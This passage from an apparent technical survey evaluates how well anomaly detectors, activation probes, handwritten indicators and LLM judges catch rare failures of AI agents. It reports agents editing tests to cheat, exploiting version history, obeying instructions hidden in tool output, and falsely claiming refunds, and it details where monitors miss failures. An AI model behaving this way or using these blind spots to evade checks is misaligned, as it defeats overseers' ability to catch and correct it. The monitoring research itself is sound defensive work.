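An unsupervised detector can also learn to treat a common failure as normal. Suppose the airline's agent tells 2,000 customers a day that a refund is on its way without calling the refund tool. If the reference data includes those runs, the nearest neighbours of the next such run are earlier copies of the same failure, so its distance score is low. An autoencoder trained on that data reconstructs the run with little error, and a next-event model assigns its events high probability.

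Nearest-neighbour methods can treat a repeated failure as normal even when it is rare. If the anomaly score uses the five nearest neighbours, five nearly identical failures in the reference set are enough to give the next one a low score. A failure that happens ten times a day produces five examples in about twelve hours.

Chen and colleagues recommend cleaning the reference data by removing log entries that contain words such as "error", "fatal" or "warning", along with the entries around them. This helps with faults that produce such entries, but an agent that falsely promises a refund may not log an error. The filter can also cause false alarms. If it removes every run in which a tool timed out and the agent retried successfully, the detector has no examples of harmless retries to learn from and may flag the next one.

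Chen and colleagues propose adding new windows to the training data when the detector classifies them as normal. This lets the detector follow gradual change, but it also adds any failures that the detector misses. Harmless runs that it wrongly flags are left out, so it may go on flagging them.

### Two experiments on agent traces

Pathak and colleagues tested several detectors on two multi-agent systems, a stock-market assistant and a research-and-writing assistant. They varied the user's request, the language model and the quality of the agents' instructions, deliberately leaving some instructions vague. The failures were therefore the agents' own mistakes, under conditions that made mistakes likely. The paper reports 4,275 traces in the first dataset and 894 in the second, although the class counts for the first add up to 4,725. About 62% of the traces in the first dataset and 64% in the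 second were failures.

A script labelled a trace as anomalous if the run departed from the path an annotator expected for that request, called any agent or tool more than once, or recorded an error. The researchers compared XGBoost, a classifier trained on labelled normal and anomalous runs, with SVDD and an isolation forest, both trained only on normal runs, and with K-means, trained without labels. They tuned the settings of all four models on a validation set.

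The table shows the results on the test runs. The false alarm rates follow from the published precision, sensitivity and class counts.

| Detector | Stock market: sensitivity | Stock market: false alarm rate | Research: sensitivity | Research: false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 97.0% | 0.4% | 98.8% | 12% |
| SVDD | 96.3% | 3.3% | 97.7% | 24% |
| Isolation forest | 96.8% | 23% | 91.9% | 16% |
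| K-means | 95.4% | 31% | 81.4% | 14% |

SVDD's false alarm rate on the stock-market data was nine times XGBoost's, although the paper describes the two as comparable because their accuracies were 96.5% and 98.0%. In the imagined service, XGBoost would raise about 370 false alarms a day with a precision of roughly 2.6%, and SVDD would raise about 3,300 with a precision of roughly 0.3%. These figures are uncertain because XGBoost's rate comes from a single false alarm among about 271 normal runs. The research test set had only about 49 normal runs, too few to rank the detectors reliably.

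The labels also favour the detectors. A run that calls a tool twice counts as anomalous by definition, and it also has more steps, which the detectors receive as input. Step and tool counts were among the most important features for both XGBoost and SVDD. The results show that a detector can recover a rule about the path a run took. They are weaker evidence about whether the user got a correct answer, since an agent that sensibly searches twice counts as a failure.

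Even with labelled examples to train on, XGBoost missed 13 of the 438 anomalous stock-market runs, and SVDD missed the same 13 plus three more. According to Pathak and colleagues, the missed anomalies tended to be short runs that left the expected path without looping or recording an error, so their features resembled those of normal runs.

The training set in Advani's experiment was 5,752 valid runs from two public collections of agent traces. GPT-5 created artificial failures by inserting one to three unsuitable steps into other valid runs, such as closing the music app in the middle of a search for new songs. The main test set held 1,000 valid runs and 836 altered ones, so 46% were anomalous.

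Three standard detectors did badly on averaged embeddings. A variational autoencoder, which rebuilds its input from a compressed and slightly randomised version, reached an F1 of 0.69. A one-class support vector machine, another boundary method, reached 0.55, and an isolation forest reached 0.53. The last two detectors scored below the F1 of about 0.63 that flagging every run in this test set would give. Their published precision and sensitivity imply that they flagged roughly three quarters of the valid runs. The autoencoder flagged about 8% of valid runs but caught only 57% of the damaged ones.

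Trajectory Guard, Advani's own detector, processes the steps in order. One part is trained to reconstruct the sequence, and another is trained to place each task close to the runs that carry it out and far from the runs of other tasks. The detector reached an F1 of 0.92, with a sensitivity of 91% and a false alarm rate of about 5%, or about 5,000 false alarms a day in the imagined service. Its sensitivity was 86% and 92% on two outside collections of failed runs, but its false alarm rate can't be measured on them because they contain no valid runs.

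Inserted steps may be easier to find than natural mistakes. They also make a run longer, and Trajectory Guard reconstructs long runs poorly, so part of its success could come from length alone. Advani acknowledges that relying on anomalies written by GPT-5 risks circularity.

The isolation forest's results suggest that its performance depends heavily on the features used. With step counts and similar features, it caught 97% of the stock-market anomalies but raised many false alarms, while on averaged embeddings from another dataset it did worse than chance. The datasets also differ in other ways, so the features may not explain the gap. Neither experiment tested detection of rare failures, and neither does the *TrajAD* benchmark, since exactly half of its 63,484 runs contain deliberately introduced faults.

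### What a few labels add

K4 learns only from normal windows, so it relies on labels that confirm normal runs rather than labels that identify failures. It draws a ball around each normal embedding, large enough to reach that embedding's k-th nearest neighbour. For each new window, it checks whether the window falls inside any ball and counts how many balls contain it. It then takes two similar measures from the new window's side and passes all four numbers to a one-class or density model.

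Training on more normal data can greatly reduce false alarms. In one HDFS experiment, the false alarm rate at 95% sensitivity fell from 71.5% with 500 training windows to 18.7% with 5,000 and 2.8% with 20,000. Chen and colleagues suggest that operators could check a few hundred normal sequences by hand. Some versions of K4 did well with 500, but the experiment above shows that so few may not be enough.

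When failures are very rare, checking that reference runs are normal adds little, because nearly all of them are. A random sample of 20,000 runs from the imagined service would contain about two failures. Using all 20,000 unchecked may be better than using 500 checked runs, provided that the detector tolerates a few failures in its reference set and no common failure has gone unnoticed.

With its best settings, K4 had false alarm rates of 0.8%, 0% and 0.5% on three public log datasets, again at 95% sensitivity. The tests used equal numbers of normal and anomalous windows, although anomalies make up only 1.5% to 7.3% of the original data. The best results also came from windows of 320 lines that started five lines apart, so neighbouring windows shared 315 lines and were far from independent. Hadadi and colleagues report that earlier researchers found training sequences repeated in the test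 data of two of the three datasets, HDFS and BGL, and that detectors did significantly worse once the repeats were removed.

FAME uses both kinds of label, with at most 100 labelled lines for each event template. On BGL, a set of supercomputer logs, it reached an F1 of 0.98 with 53,287 labelled lines, one seventy-sixth of full labelling. If every labelled line from a template is normal, Wang and colleagues still train a classifier, because a few anomalies may remain among the unlabelled lines. If every labelled line in a group of templates is anomalous, FAME can flag the whole group without further checks. This is riskier than they suggest, because even if the 100 lines were a random sample, up to about 3% of a template's lines could still be normal, and each would cause a false alarm.

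Wadhwa and Nath (2026), in *TripletAD*, study anomaly detection with a small number of labelled anomalies. Their method trains on groups of three examples. It pulls an anchor and another example of the same class together, and pushes an example of the opposite class away. Every group contains at least one anomaly, so if 1% of the data are anomalous, the method uses each labelled anomaly about 100 times per pass through the data.

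On a speech dataset where 1.65% of the examples are anomalies, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.093 with ten labelled anomalies, 0.252 with 21 and 0.394 with 43. A random ranking would score about 0.017. The detector was weak with ten labels, and three of the competing methods did slightly better with the same ten. All the methods used labelled anomalies, so the experiment does not measure how much ten labels improve on none.

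Even with labels, detection got worse as anomalies became rarer. Across eight text and image datasets, TripletAD's average area was 0.520 when about 5% of the examples were anomalies, 0.346 at 2% and 0.244 at 1%. Part of this drop is expected because precision falls with the base rate, but the training sets also contained fewer anomalies to learn from. The imagined service's base rate is a hundred times lower than 1%.

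Wadhwa and Nath also trained the method on labelled errors and applied it to failed agent runs, each with one deliberately inserted error. It identified the faulty step in 68.8% of the test runs, compared with 35.6% for a random choice. Because every run contained an error, the test measures how well the method locates a known failure and gives no false alarm rate.

At one failure in 10,000 runs, a reviewer choosing the imagined service's runs at random would have to read about 430,000 of them to collect even 43 labelled failures. In practice the labels would come mostly from customer complaints and earlier alarms, so a detector trained on them would be best at finding the kinds of failure that customers or monitors had already noticed.

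## Anomaly detection on a model's internal signals

Logs record what an agent did, but not how the model arrived at it. Token probabilities and activations are internal signals that carry some of that information, and both can differ between runs whose text looks equally good. Suppose an airline's AI agent can't find a booking reference and invents one. The reply may read as fluently as a correct one, but the model may have given the invented characters low probabilities. Its activations may also differ from those in a correct run, because copying a reference from a tool's output and making one up are different computations.

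### Token probabilities

The simplest score is the logarithm of the lowest probability the model gave to any token in a step. If a step has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.02, its score is ln 0.02, or about −3.9.

Schirmer and colleagues compared this signal with an external verifier, a second model trained to judge each step of a mathematical solution. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small language model, wrote the solutions, and another model checked the final answers. They calibrated each monitor's threshold to limit false alarms. At a false alarm level near 30%, monitors using the verifier detected over 90% of the wrong solutions, compared with about half for monitors using token probabilities. Measures based on the model's full list of possible next tokens did no better than the lowest token probability.

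Mistral solved only 26% of the problems, so the experiment gives little direct evidence about rare failures. With 74% of runs failing, about 90% of the verifier's alarms would be correct even at that false alarm rate. In the imagined service, the verifier would raise about 30,000 false alarms a day and catch nine failures. The token-probability monitor would raise as many false alarms and catch five failures, but it needs almost no extra computation, while the verifier has to run at every step.

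Token probabilities are a weak signal partly because a low probability often reflects a choice of wording. After "Your new flight leaves", the model might reasonably write "on", "at" or "tomorrow", so each gets only a share of the probability. Mistakes can also get high probabilities. If an agent misread a date early in the conversation, it will probably assign a high probability to the same wrong date later, because it is copying from its own text.

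### A detector built on activations

In Llama 3 8B, a mid-sized open model, each layer produces 4,096 activations for every token. The standard anomaly score for these activations is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a run's activations are from the average of trusted runs, accounting for how activations normally vary together.

The operator first chooses a layer and a position, such as the last token of the reply, and records the activations there for n trusted runs. Each run gives a list x of d numbers. From these lists the operator estimates the mean μ and the covariance matrix C, which holds the variance of every activation and the covariance of every pair:

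μ = (1/n) Σ xᵢ

C = (1/(n − 1)) Σ (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ

The score of a new run is

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ))

With a single activation, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean. With more than one, D also depends on how the activations are correlated. Suppose two activations each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. A run at (2, 2) has a D of about 2.1. A run at (2, −2) is the same straight-line distance from the mean, but its D is about 8.9 because the two activations have moved in opposite directions.

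Finally, the operator scores some further trusted runs and sets the threshold, for example at the value that 1% of them exceed.

In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) tested this detector on six open models, with about 206,000 safe examples per model. The unsafe examples were hateful language, requests for harmful content, and prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the detector caught between 26% and 64% of the unsafe examples, depending on the model. A probe trained on labelled unsafe examples caught between 88% and 96%. The imagined service would have about 5,000 false alarms a day at a 5% rate.

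### Where the detector breaks

A covariance matrix for 4,096 activations has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With 4,096 reference runs or fewer, it has no inverse and the formula gives no answer. With slightly more, the inverse exists but is unreliable. Suppose the activations follow a multivariate bell curve and the operator has 5,000 trusted runs. Among those runs, D² averages about 4,100. Among new harmless runs it averages

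d(n + 1)(n − 1) / (n(n − d − 2))

which is about 22,700. A threshold set on the reference runs themselves would flag practically every new run. Even with 100,000 reference runs, a threshold meant to flag 1% would flag more than a third. Setting the threshold on trusted runs kept out of the fit solves this problem, but the errors in the covariance estimate still blur the difference between harmless runs and failures.

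Even with a perfect estimate, D² for 4,096 activations varies among harmless runs with a standard deviation of about 90. A failure that shifts the activations by five standard deviations in one direction adds only about 25, so the ordinary variation in the other directions hides it.

One remedy is to ignore correlations, which leaves fewer quantities to estimate. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a detector that does this. It takes the change in activations from one layer to the next, divides each number by its own standard deviation, and combines the resulting scores across all layers. It uses every layer because the most informative ones differed between model families. However, because it ignores correlations, it would give the runs at (2, 2) and (2, −2) the same score.

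Chen, Kur and colleagues instead used a sparse autoencoder to get a smaller description of each run. This network rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. In some of their models, about 100 of 16,384 features were active for a typical input. They tested two versions of a detector that finds the group of safe examples nearest to a new input and compares the input with that group on a selection of features. With this much reference data, the detectors improved only slightly on the plain Mahalanobis distance. Their average AUROCs on the five larger models were 0.904 and 0.909, against 0.893 for the plain distance.

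New topics can also cause false alarms. If the airline's agent starts booking hotels, its activations will shift, and the detector can't tell this from a failure. When Chen, Kur and colleagues added two kinds of harmless text that were absent from the reference data, one of their own detectors flagged between 12% and 92% of harmless inputs across the six models. On one model its AUROC was 0.265, so it usually ranked unsafe inputs below harmless ones.

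Adjusting the scores within each group, using 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data, reduced the false alarm rate to at most 4.1%. The adjusted detector is no longer unsupervised, because it needs labelled failures. It also needs examples of the new topic, which an operator has only after the topic has appeared.

Some failures may not produce unusual activations. An agent might read 03/04 as 3 April when the customer meant 4 March. It still finds a date, calls the booking tool and confirms the change, as it does in a correct run. If the model uses the same internal features in both cases, the two runs will be equally distant from the trusted runs, and more reference data won't help tell them apart.

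### The quirky-models study

Mechanistic anomaly detection means searching for runs in which a model reached its output by an unusual internal process, even if the output looks normal. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested the idea in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, using models they had trained to work in two ways.

The models answered questions on subjects such as arithmetic, science, city populations and the sentiment of a text. They learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice, and to follow a faulty rule of thumb, which gives the right answer to only some questions, when it contained Bob. An anomaly detector could succeed just by flagging an unfamiliar name, so the researchers replaced the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names. For one detector on one model, this made detection harder or no easier on every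 task except modular addition (arithmetic in which numbers wrap round, as on a clock).

They fine-tuned two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, separately for each task. The trusted set contained the easiest quarter of the questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contained the hardest quarter, with twelve other names of each kind. The detectors therefore had to distinguish a change in how the model worked from a mere increase in question difficulty.

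The researchers tried raw activations, sparse autoencoder features, and attribution scores, which estimate how much the answer would change if part of the network behaved differently. They also tested a probe trained to recognise common misconceptions and a measure of how far rephrasing the question shifted the answer. The scoring rules included the Mahalanobis distance, the number of active features never seen in trusted runs, and the local outlier factor, which compares the density of data around a run with the density around its neighbours. One group of rules could also use the unlabelled test data.

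The table shows the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector on raw activations for eight of the ten tasks. Mistral's figures come from one layer, and Llama's come from all recorded layers combined. "Not learned" marks cases where, according to the paper, the model had not properly learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 |
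| Multiplication | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.96 (not learned) | 0.96 |
| City populations | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.52 (not learned) |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.73 | 0.53 (not learned) |
| Sentiment | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Science questions | 0.38 | 0.37 (not learned) |

No detector worked across all models and tasks. The best detector that used only trusted data had an average AUROC of about 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. The best with access to the unlabelled test data reached 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. Llama's averages include tasks on which it never learned the faulty behaviour, so there was little to detect. But the Mahalanobis detector also did worse on Llama across the four tasks in the table that both models learned, averaging 0.76 compared with 0.92 on Mistral.

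On the science questions, the detector did worse than chance because of an unintended imbalance in the data. Over 99% of the easy questions had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false", so the test runs differed from the trusted runs in a way unrelated to the names.

Another scoring rule would not have helped much. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's results had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with those of the count of unseen features. All the detectors did poorly where the average activations for the two kinds of name were close together relative to their spread. Results from attribution scores were less correlated, at 0.60, but simply combining these scores with activations did not improve detection.

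Johnston and colleagues also separated the questions on which the two rules give the same answer from those on which they differ. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector's average AUROC was 0.83 when the answers agreed and 0.79 when they differed. The detector detected which rule the prompt called for, and did so just as well when both rules gave the same answer, so an operator who cares only about wrong answers would count many of its successful detections as false alarms.

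The study reports no false alarm rates, and anomalies were common in its test data. As a rough guide, if the scores of normal and anomalous runs followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.85 would mean catching about 19% of failures at a false alarm rate of 1%, and about 1% of failures at a rate of 0.01%.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, replaced distances between activations with a test of how weight changes affect predictions. Their method makes many copies of the model with slightly altered weights and measures how well each copy predicts the outputs for a set of trusted examples and for the new run. If the same alterations worsen predictions for both, the new run probably relies on the same internal mechanisms as the trusted examples. If the two sets of errors are only weakly correlated across copies, the method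 flags the run as anomalous.

Keenan and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.98 or more on language models with implanted failures. Under the bell-curve assumption, an AUROC of 0.98 would mean catching about 72% of failures at a false alarm rate of 1% and 21% at 0.01%. Implanted failures are probably easier to detect than natural ones, though. The models had learned to misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared, and the paper's theory assumes that the mechanism behind a failure stays separate from normal work. A natural failure, such as misreading a date, may not involve a separate mechanism.

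### Probes trained on labels

Unlike the Mahalanobis detector, a probe usually needs labelled failures. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum of the activations, so it measures movement in one direction. If a failure shifts the activations by five standard deviations in that direction, the probe's score also shifts by five standard deviations, and variation in perpendicular directions has no effect. Training uses the labels to choose the direction, which helps explain the probe's advantage in the tests by Chen, Kur and colleagues.

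*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives some of the most detailed false alarm rates for probes meant for production. The Google DeepMind researchers trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google deployed in Gemini. They chose thresholds by weighting false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

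The short ordinary prompts in the test were coding requests from real users. The long ones, averaging over 900,000 tokens, were similar requests with whole code repositories added. The table shows four of the designs.

| How the probe combines its token scores | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Long harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
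| Weighted average | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Highest average over any ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Highest single token, in each of 20 sub-scores | 1.1% | 82.1% | 0.0% |

Probes that average scores over a very long prompt raise few false alarms but miss nearly everything, because the average dilutes a short harmful request. A probe that takes the maximum over single tokens can raise a false alarm if any one of hundreds of thousands of tokens in harmless code scores high. Averaging over ten tokens at a time avoids both problems, and Kramár and colleagues chose that design for their further experiments.

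Across all the probes, false alarm rates on short ordinary prompts ranged from 0.1% to 1.9%, which would mean 100 to 1,900 false alarms a day in the imagined service. The selected probe did worse on harmless questions about cybersecurity, flagging 6.7% of single prompts and 11.5% of longer conversations. These rates come from offline test sets and may differ in live use.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares probes trained on labelled data, using a threshold chosen to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Although this rate was chosen and is not a result, it suggests what developers consider tolerable. The paper reports that such probes add practically no computation.

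Results for agents are less encouraging. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, trained a probe to predict whether an agent would carry out an instruction hidden in a tool's output. The agent attempted each test case ten times. Across individual attempts, the probe had an AUROC of 0.922. But at a threshold designed to keep false alarms below 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the hidden instruction. The threshold was the second-highest score among 100 harmless calibration cases, and no harmful attempt scored above it.

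Two other monitors in the same test had thresholds meant to keep false alarms within 10%, but they flagged 18.7% and 20.0% of harmless cases. Gao calculates that the probability of a rate as high as 18.7% would have been about 0.2% if the test cases had resembled the calibration cases. False alarms may also be more common on some tasks than others. At the stricter setting, a monitor that read only text and task information flagged 2.7% of harmless cases overall but 14.3% of those involving the messaging service Slack.

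Activations did help on a test of recognising high-stakes requests. A monitor that used only text features caught 38% of these requests at the stricter setting. Adding activations raised this to 64%, with a false alarm rate of 0.7%. But Gao found that none of the monitors in the four test settings met all the requirements for a usable alarm.

Updating the underlying model can also change a probe's false alarm rate. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model without changing the probes or their thresholds. The false alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, which would raise the imagined service's false alarms from about 1,000 to about 15,000 a day.

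The AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of these tests. An update that raises every score by the same amount keeps the ranking the same but pushes more harmless prompts over the threshold. In the first nine tests, Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the new model and used the scores to reset the threshold, which brought the average false alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target without new labels. A Mahalanobis detector would also need a new mean and covariance, because both describe the old model's activations.

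## Expert-built indicators compared with anomaly detectors

Experts build an indicator from a known failure, whereas an anomaly detector learns from normal runs. According to *CodeAD* (2025), a paper on log monitoring, many large cloud companies still rely on simple handwritten rules.

### How an expert builds an indicator

Suppose a customer complains that the airline's agent promised a refund that never arrived. An engineer reads the run and finds that the agent never called the refund tool. The engineer writes a rule that flags any run where the agent says a refund is on its way but makes no successful refund call.

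The rule flags 600 of one day's 100,000 runs. The engineer reads 50 of them, and all 50 are harmless, because the customers were asking about refunds that earlier runs had issued. The engineer then limits the rule to bookings with no refund on record in the payment system. The rule now flags 12 runs, including three of the day's ten failures. The other nine are false alarms among the 99,990 runs that did not fail, a false alarm rate of about 0.009%.

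The revised rule needs to be tested on another day's runs, because the engineer adjusted it to fit the first day's. Revision can also remove true alarms. For example, if the airline has already refunded a customer's baggage fee, the new condition will hide a missing ticket refund on the same booking.

An agent that repeats a call with identical arguments may be stuck, but it may also be waiting for a payment to clear, so a rule that flags repeated calls might exempt tools that check a status. An alarm for many steps without progress requires a definition of progress. For a coding agent, progress might mean an increase in passing tests, but an agent that spends 30 steps reading an unfamiliar project makes no progress by that measure.

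A rule about editing test files depends just as much on the setting. Zhong and colleagues used one to identify cheating on ImpossibleBench, a benchmark that includes deliberately unsolvable programming tasks. The rule flags the use of one text-replacement command on a file that is in a tests folder or has a test file's name. Every such edit is cheating on these tasks because they have no honest solution. In ordinary software work, users often ask an agent to update tests, and the rule would flag those edits too. It would also miss an agent that changed a test with a different command.

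An indicator written as a description for an LLM judge can cover wordings and commands that a fixed rule would have to list one by one. The description can also define what counts as the failure. Naagarajan and Streif asked a judge, Mistral-Small-24B, to name the step at which each failed run went wrong. On one set of airline runs, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% when they explained that if an agent gives up, the right answer is the step where it gives up. The test did not measure false alarms, because every run in it had failed.

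Language models can also write fixed rules, but *CodeAD* warns that these rules often fit the examples too closely, for instance by matching one particular IP address instead of the general pattern.

### Why indicators may raise fewer false alarms

The argument for indicators comes from computer security. Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, examined systems that learn a profile of normal network traffic and flag deviations from it. They observed that operators rarely used such systems, despite extensive research. They attributed this partly to a "semantic gap", meaning that the detector flags activity as unusual but the operator still has to work out what it means.

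An indicator narrows this gap because its author had a reason for choosing the sign it detects. The wheelchair request and the band's nine instrument cases are unusual, but neither involves an unpaid refund, so the refund rule doesn't flag them. When the rule does raise an alarm, the reviewer also knows what to check.

A rule can take into account why a sign matters. In the case of the school party that moved 40 seats, an indicator for agents that do more than the customer asked would compare the 40 changes made with the 40 requested and raise no alarm.

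A narrow indicator can miss most failures and still have much better precision than a detector that finds nearly all of them. An alarm from the refund rule multiplies the odds of failure by 30% / 0.009%, or about 3,300. An alarm from the earlier monitor, which has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false alarm rate, multiplies them by 90. The advantage shrinks as the operator adds rules for other failures. Twenty rules that each raise nine false alarms a day could together raise up to 180.

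There is little direct evidence for the argument. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, drew on 14 expert interviews about detecting AI systems that operate outside human control. One interviewee, an AI security engineer who had worked in detection operations, described years of trying to flag anomalous server or browser behaviour automatically, and said "we never really succeeded at that". Based on this account, Bollinger and colleagues report that signatures curated by people have worked better in practice than automated anomaly flags.

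This is one expert's opinion about earlier security tools, which did not monitor AI agents, and it includes no false alarm rates. Axelsson's figures from 2000 only partly support it. A signature detector came close to his target for false alarms, but so did a statistical model of normal system calls.

Bollinger and colleagues asked three other experts about behavioural signs. The experts favoured signs in what a system produces, such as over-thoroughness, or doing far more than a task requires. They considered timing less reliable, partly because an agent that splits a large task into ordinary steps may work at an ordinary pace. The experts were discussing how to tell autonomous AI from people who misuse AI in cyberattacks, and nobody has measured how often the signs appear in harmless runs.

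### What indicators miss and what they wrongly flag

An expert-built indicator can't detect a kind of failure that nobody has thought of. Suppose the imagined service has ten failures a day, six of them of kinds that the operator's rules cover, and the rules catch 80% of those six, or about five a day. The rules will miss the four failures of other kinds however many alarms the operator is willing to review, whereas an anomaly detector might catch them if its threshold were low enough.

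For this reason, an AI safety researcher Bollinger and colleagues interviewed called anomaly detection the best available approach to threats nobody has seen before. Another interviewee pointed out that agents increasingly write custom infrastructure for each deployment, which leaves no shared signature to look for. These experts and the security engineer may all be right, because curated signatures can work better on known failures but be useless for new ones.

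LLM judges have the same limitation. For example, one judge accepted the version-history exploit until Zhong and colleagues described it, though that experiment tested only one judge on one action, so it doesn't show how often such misses happen. A general instruction to look for suspicious behaviour does give judges some chance of catching unfamiliar failures.

Indicators also flag ordinary work. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) tested rules for finding unapproved AI agents on company computers. One rule flagged programs that start command shells while keeping encrypted internet connections open. It caught a coding agent, but also flagged the VS Code editor and the Windows desktop program, which do the same things for harmless reasons. The rules missed an agent that ran its model on the local machine and so had no such connection, and another that worked through a browser instead of a shell.

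*Detecting Shadow AI* proposes a detector that also looks at which remote service a program contacts. The detector reached an F1 of 1.00, compared with 0.72 and 0.77 for the behavioural rules, and could tell an agent from a harmless program that behaved identically but contacted another service. However, the reported test had only nine harmless workloads, so even with no false alarms, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 28%. The detector also misses agents whose service it can't identify.

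### Simple signs and learned detectors on the same runs

Naagarajan and Streif compared several simple indicators with anomaly detectors on their customer-service runs. The comparison included structural baselines, which measure a run's shape, such as its length, without using a model. If failed runs tend to be longer, a detector that mostly responds to length may appear to detect failure.

The main test set had 660 runs, of which 64 succeeded. The figures for the two signs marked with an asterisk come from a smaller set of 165 runs, so they are less comparable with the others.

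| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Phrases that suggest giving up* | 0.594 |
| A tool call that returned an error* | 0.684 |
| Repeated calls and tool sequences | 0.570 |
| The same, plus repeated text | 0.670 |
| Tool sequences absent from successful runs | 0.619 |
| Distance of the text from successful runs | 0.551 |
| Distance of activations from successful runs | 0.787 |
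| LLM judge | 0.433 |

The activation detector did best, but counting steps came fairly close. Part of the detector's advantage comes from transcript length. When Naagarajan and Streif removed the part of its score that length could predict, its AUROC fell to 0.679. On a separate set of failures without tool errors, its AUROC was only 0.624, with a confidence interval from 0.523 to 0.720.

Transcript length would also make a poor general indicator of failure. Failed runs tended to be longer than successful ones in the airline service (AUROC 0.740) but slightly shorter in retail (AUROC 0.456). A length rule that an expert wrote for one service could therefore rank successful runs as more suspicious than failed ones in the other.

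The text detector scores only the agent's side of the conversation, yet its AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547 when a local open model replaced GPT-4o in the role of the customer, with the agent's settings unchanged. The activation detector's AUROC changed little, from 0.781 to 0.810. A text detector that does well with simulated customers may therefore do much worse with real ones.

Repetition was a weak sign of failure because most of the failing agents gave up early and had little time to loop. On the measure of repeated calls and tool sequences, 27.2% of failed runs and 14.1% of successful ones scored above zero. If those rates held in the imagined service, an alarm for any repetition would each day catch about three failures and flag about 14,000 harmless runs. Only nine successful runs scored above zero, so the true rate could easily be half of 14.1% or nearly twice that.

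The LLM judge did no better than chance. Naagarajan and Streif asked Mistral-Small-24B to score each run for failure from 0 to 100, and it answered 100 for 640 of the 660 runs, including all 64 successes. They then used the probability the model assigned to a verdict of failure, which varied from run to run. This probability averaged slightly higher for successful runs (0.955) than for failed ones (0.937).

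The judge could not inspect the final state of the database, which determines success in this benchmark, and its prompt did not describe the kind of failure to look for. A better prompt may not be enough, since no combination of five judges and five prompting strategies in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 on a related benchmark. The paper recommends checking an agent's claims directly against the state of its environment when the stakes are higher. The revised refund rule does this by checking the payment system.

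None of the signals in the table is close to precise enough for rare failures. Naagarajan and Streif also combined activations, text and tool errors into one score, which caught 63.2% of failures at a false alarm rate of 10%. They calculate a precision of 6% if 1% of runs fail. At the same rates, the imagined service would detect six failures a day and raise about 10,000 false alarms, a precision of about 0.06%. They conclude that such a monitor should rank runs for people to review.

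Experts could turn some of the detectors' findings into indicators. The activation detector flagged runs in which the agent had called a tool with a made-up order number, "#W0000000", while the text detector did not flag them. After reading one such run, an expert can write a rule that flags any order number that appears neither in the customer's messages nor in an earlier tool result.

### Comparing groups of runs with Hodoscope

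Hodoscope, a tool from Zhong and colleagues, ranks actions for review to find behaviour that nobody has written a rule for yet. It compares groups of runs, so an action can rank high without being rare overall.

A language model first summarises each action in two short lines, covering what the agent did and why, without the names of files or projects. A search for a function in one project then looks much like the same search in another. After placing the summaries' embeddings on a two-dimensional map, the software estimates how densely each group's actions fill each part of it and calculates

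density difference = density in this group − average density in the other groups

If the density at some point is 0.6 for one model and 0.1 and 0.3 for two others, the difference is 0.6 minus the others' average of 0.2, or 0.4. The action with the largest difference comes first in the review list. To choose each later action, Hodoscope multiplies a weight, which rises with the density difference, by the distance to the nearest action already on the list. The distance keeps the top of the list from filling with near-copies of one command.

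Zhong and colleagues tested the method on more than 63,000 actions from three benchmarks. They compared MiniMax-M2.5 with 14 other models on Commit0, and iQuest-Coder with four others on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. On ImpossibleBench, they compared one model's behaviour on impossible tasks with its behaviour on the original versions. They took the correct labels from fixed rules for detecting test editing or exploitation of version history.

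The table shows how many actions a reviewer would read, on average, up to and including the first confirmed case of misbehaviour.

| Benchmark | Misbehaving share of the target group's actions | Hodoscope | Outlier detector | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 17.3% | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| SWE-bench | 3.3% | 3 | 87 | 29 |
| ImpossibleBench | 1.1% | 4 | 20 | 91 |

Hodoscope needed 6 to 23 times fewer actions than random sampling. The outlier detector ranked actions by how poorly they fitted the clusters formed by the other groups. It did worse than Hodoscope on all three benchmarks, even though the researchers used the answer key to choose its best setting for each. According to Zhong and colleagues, the detector can't distinguish one-off oddities from a concentrated pattern in one group. An agent that repeatedly exploits the same loophole produces such a pattern.

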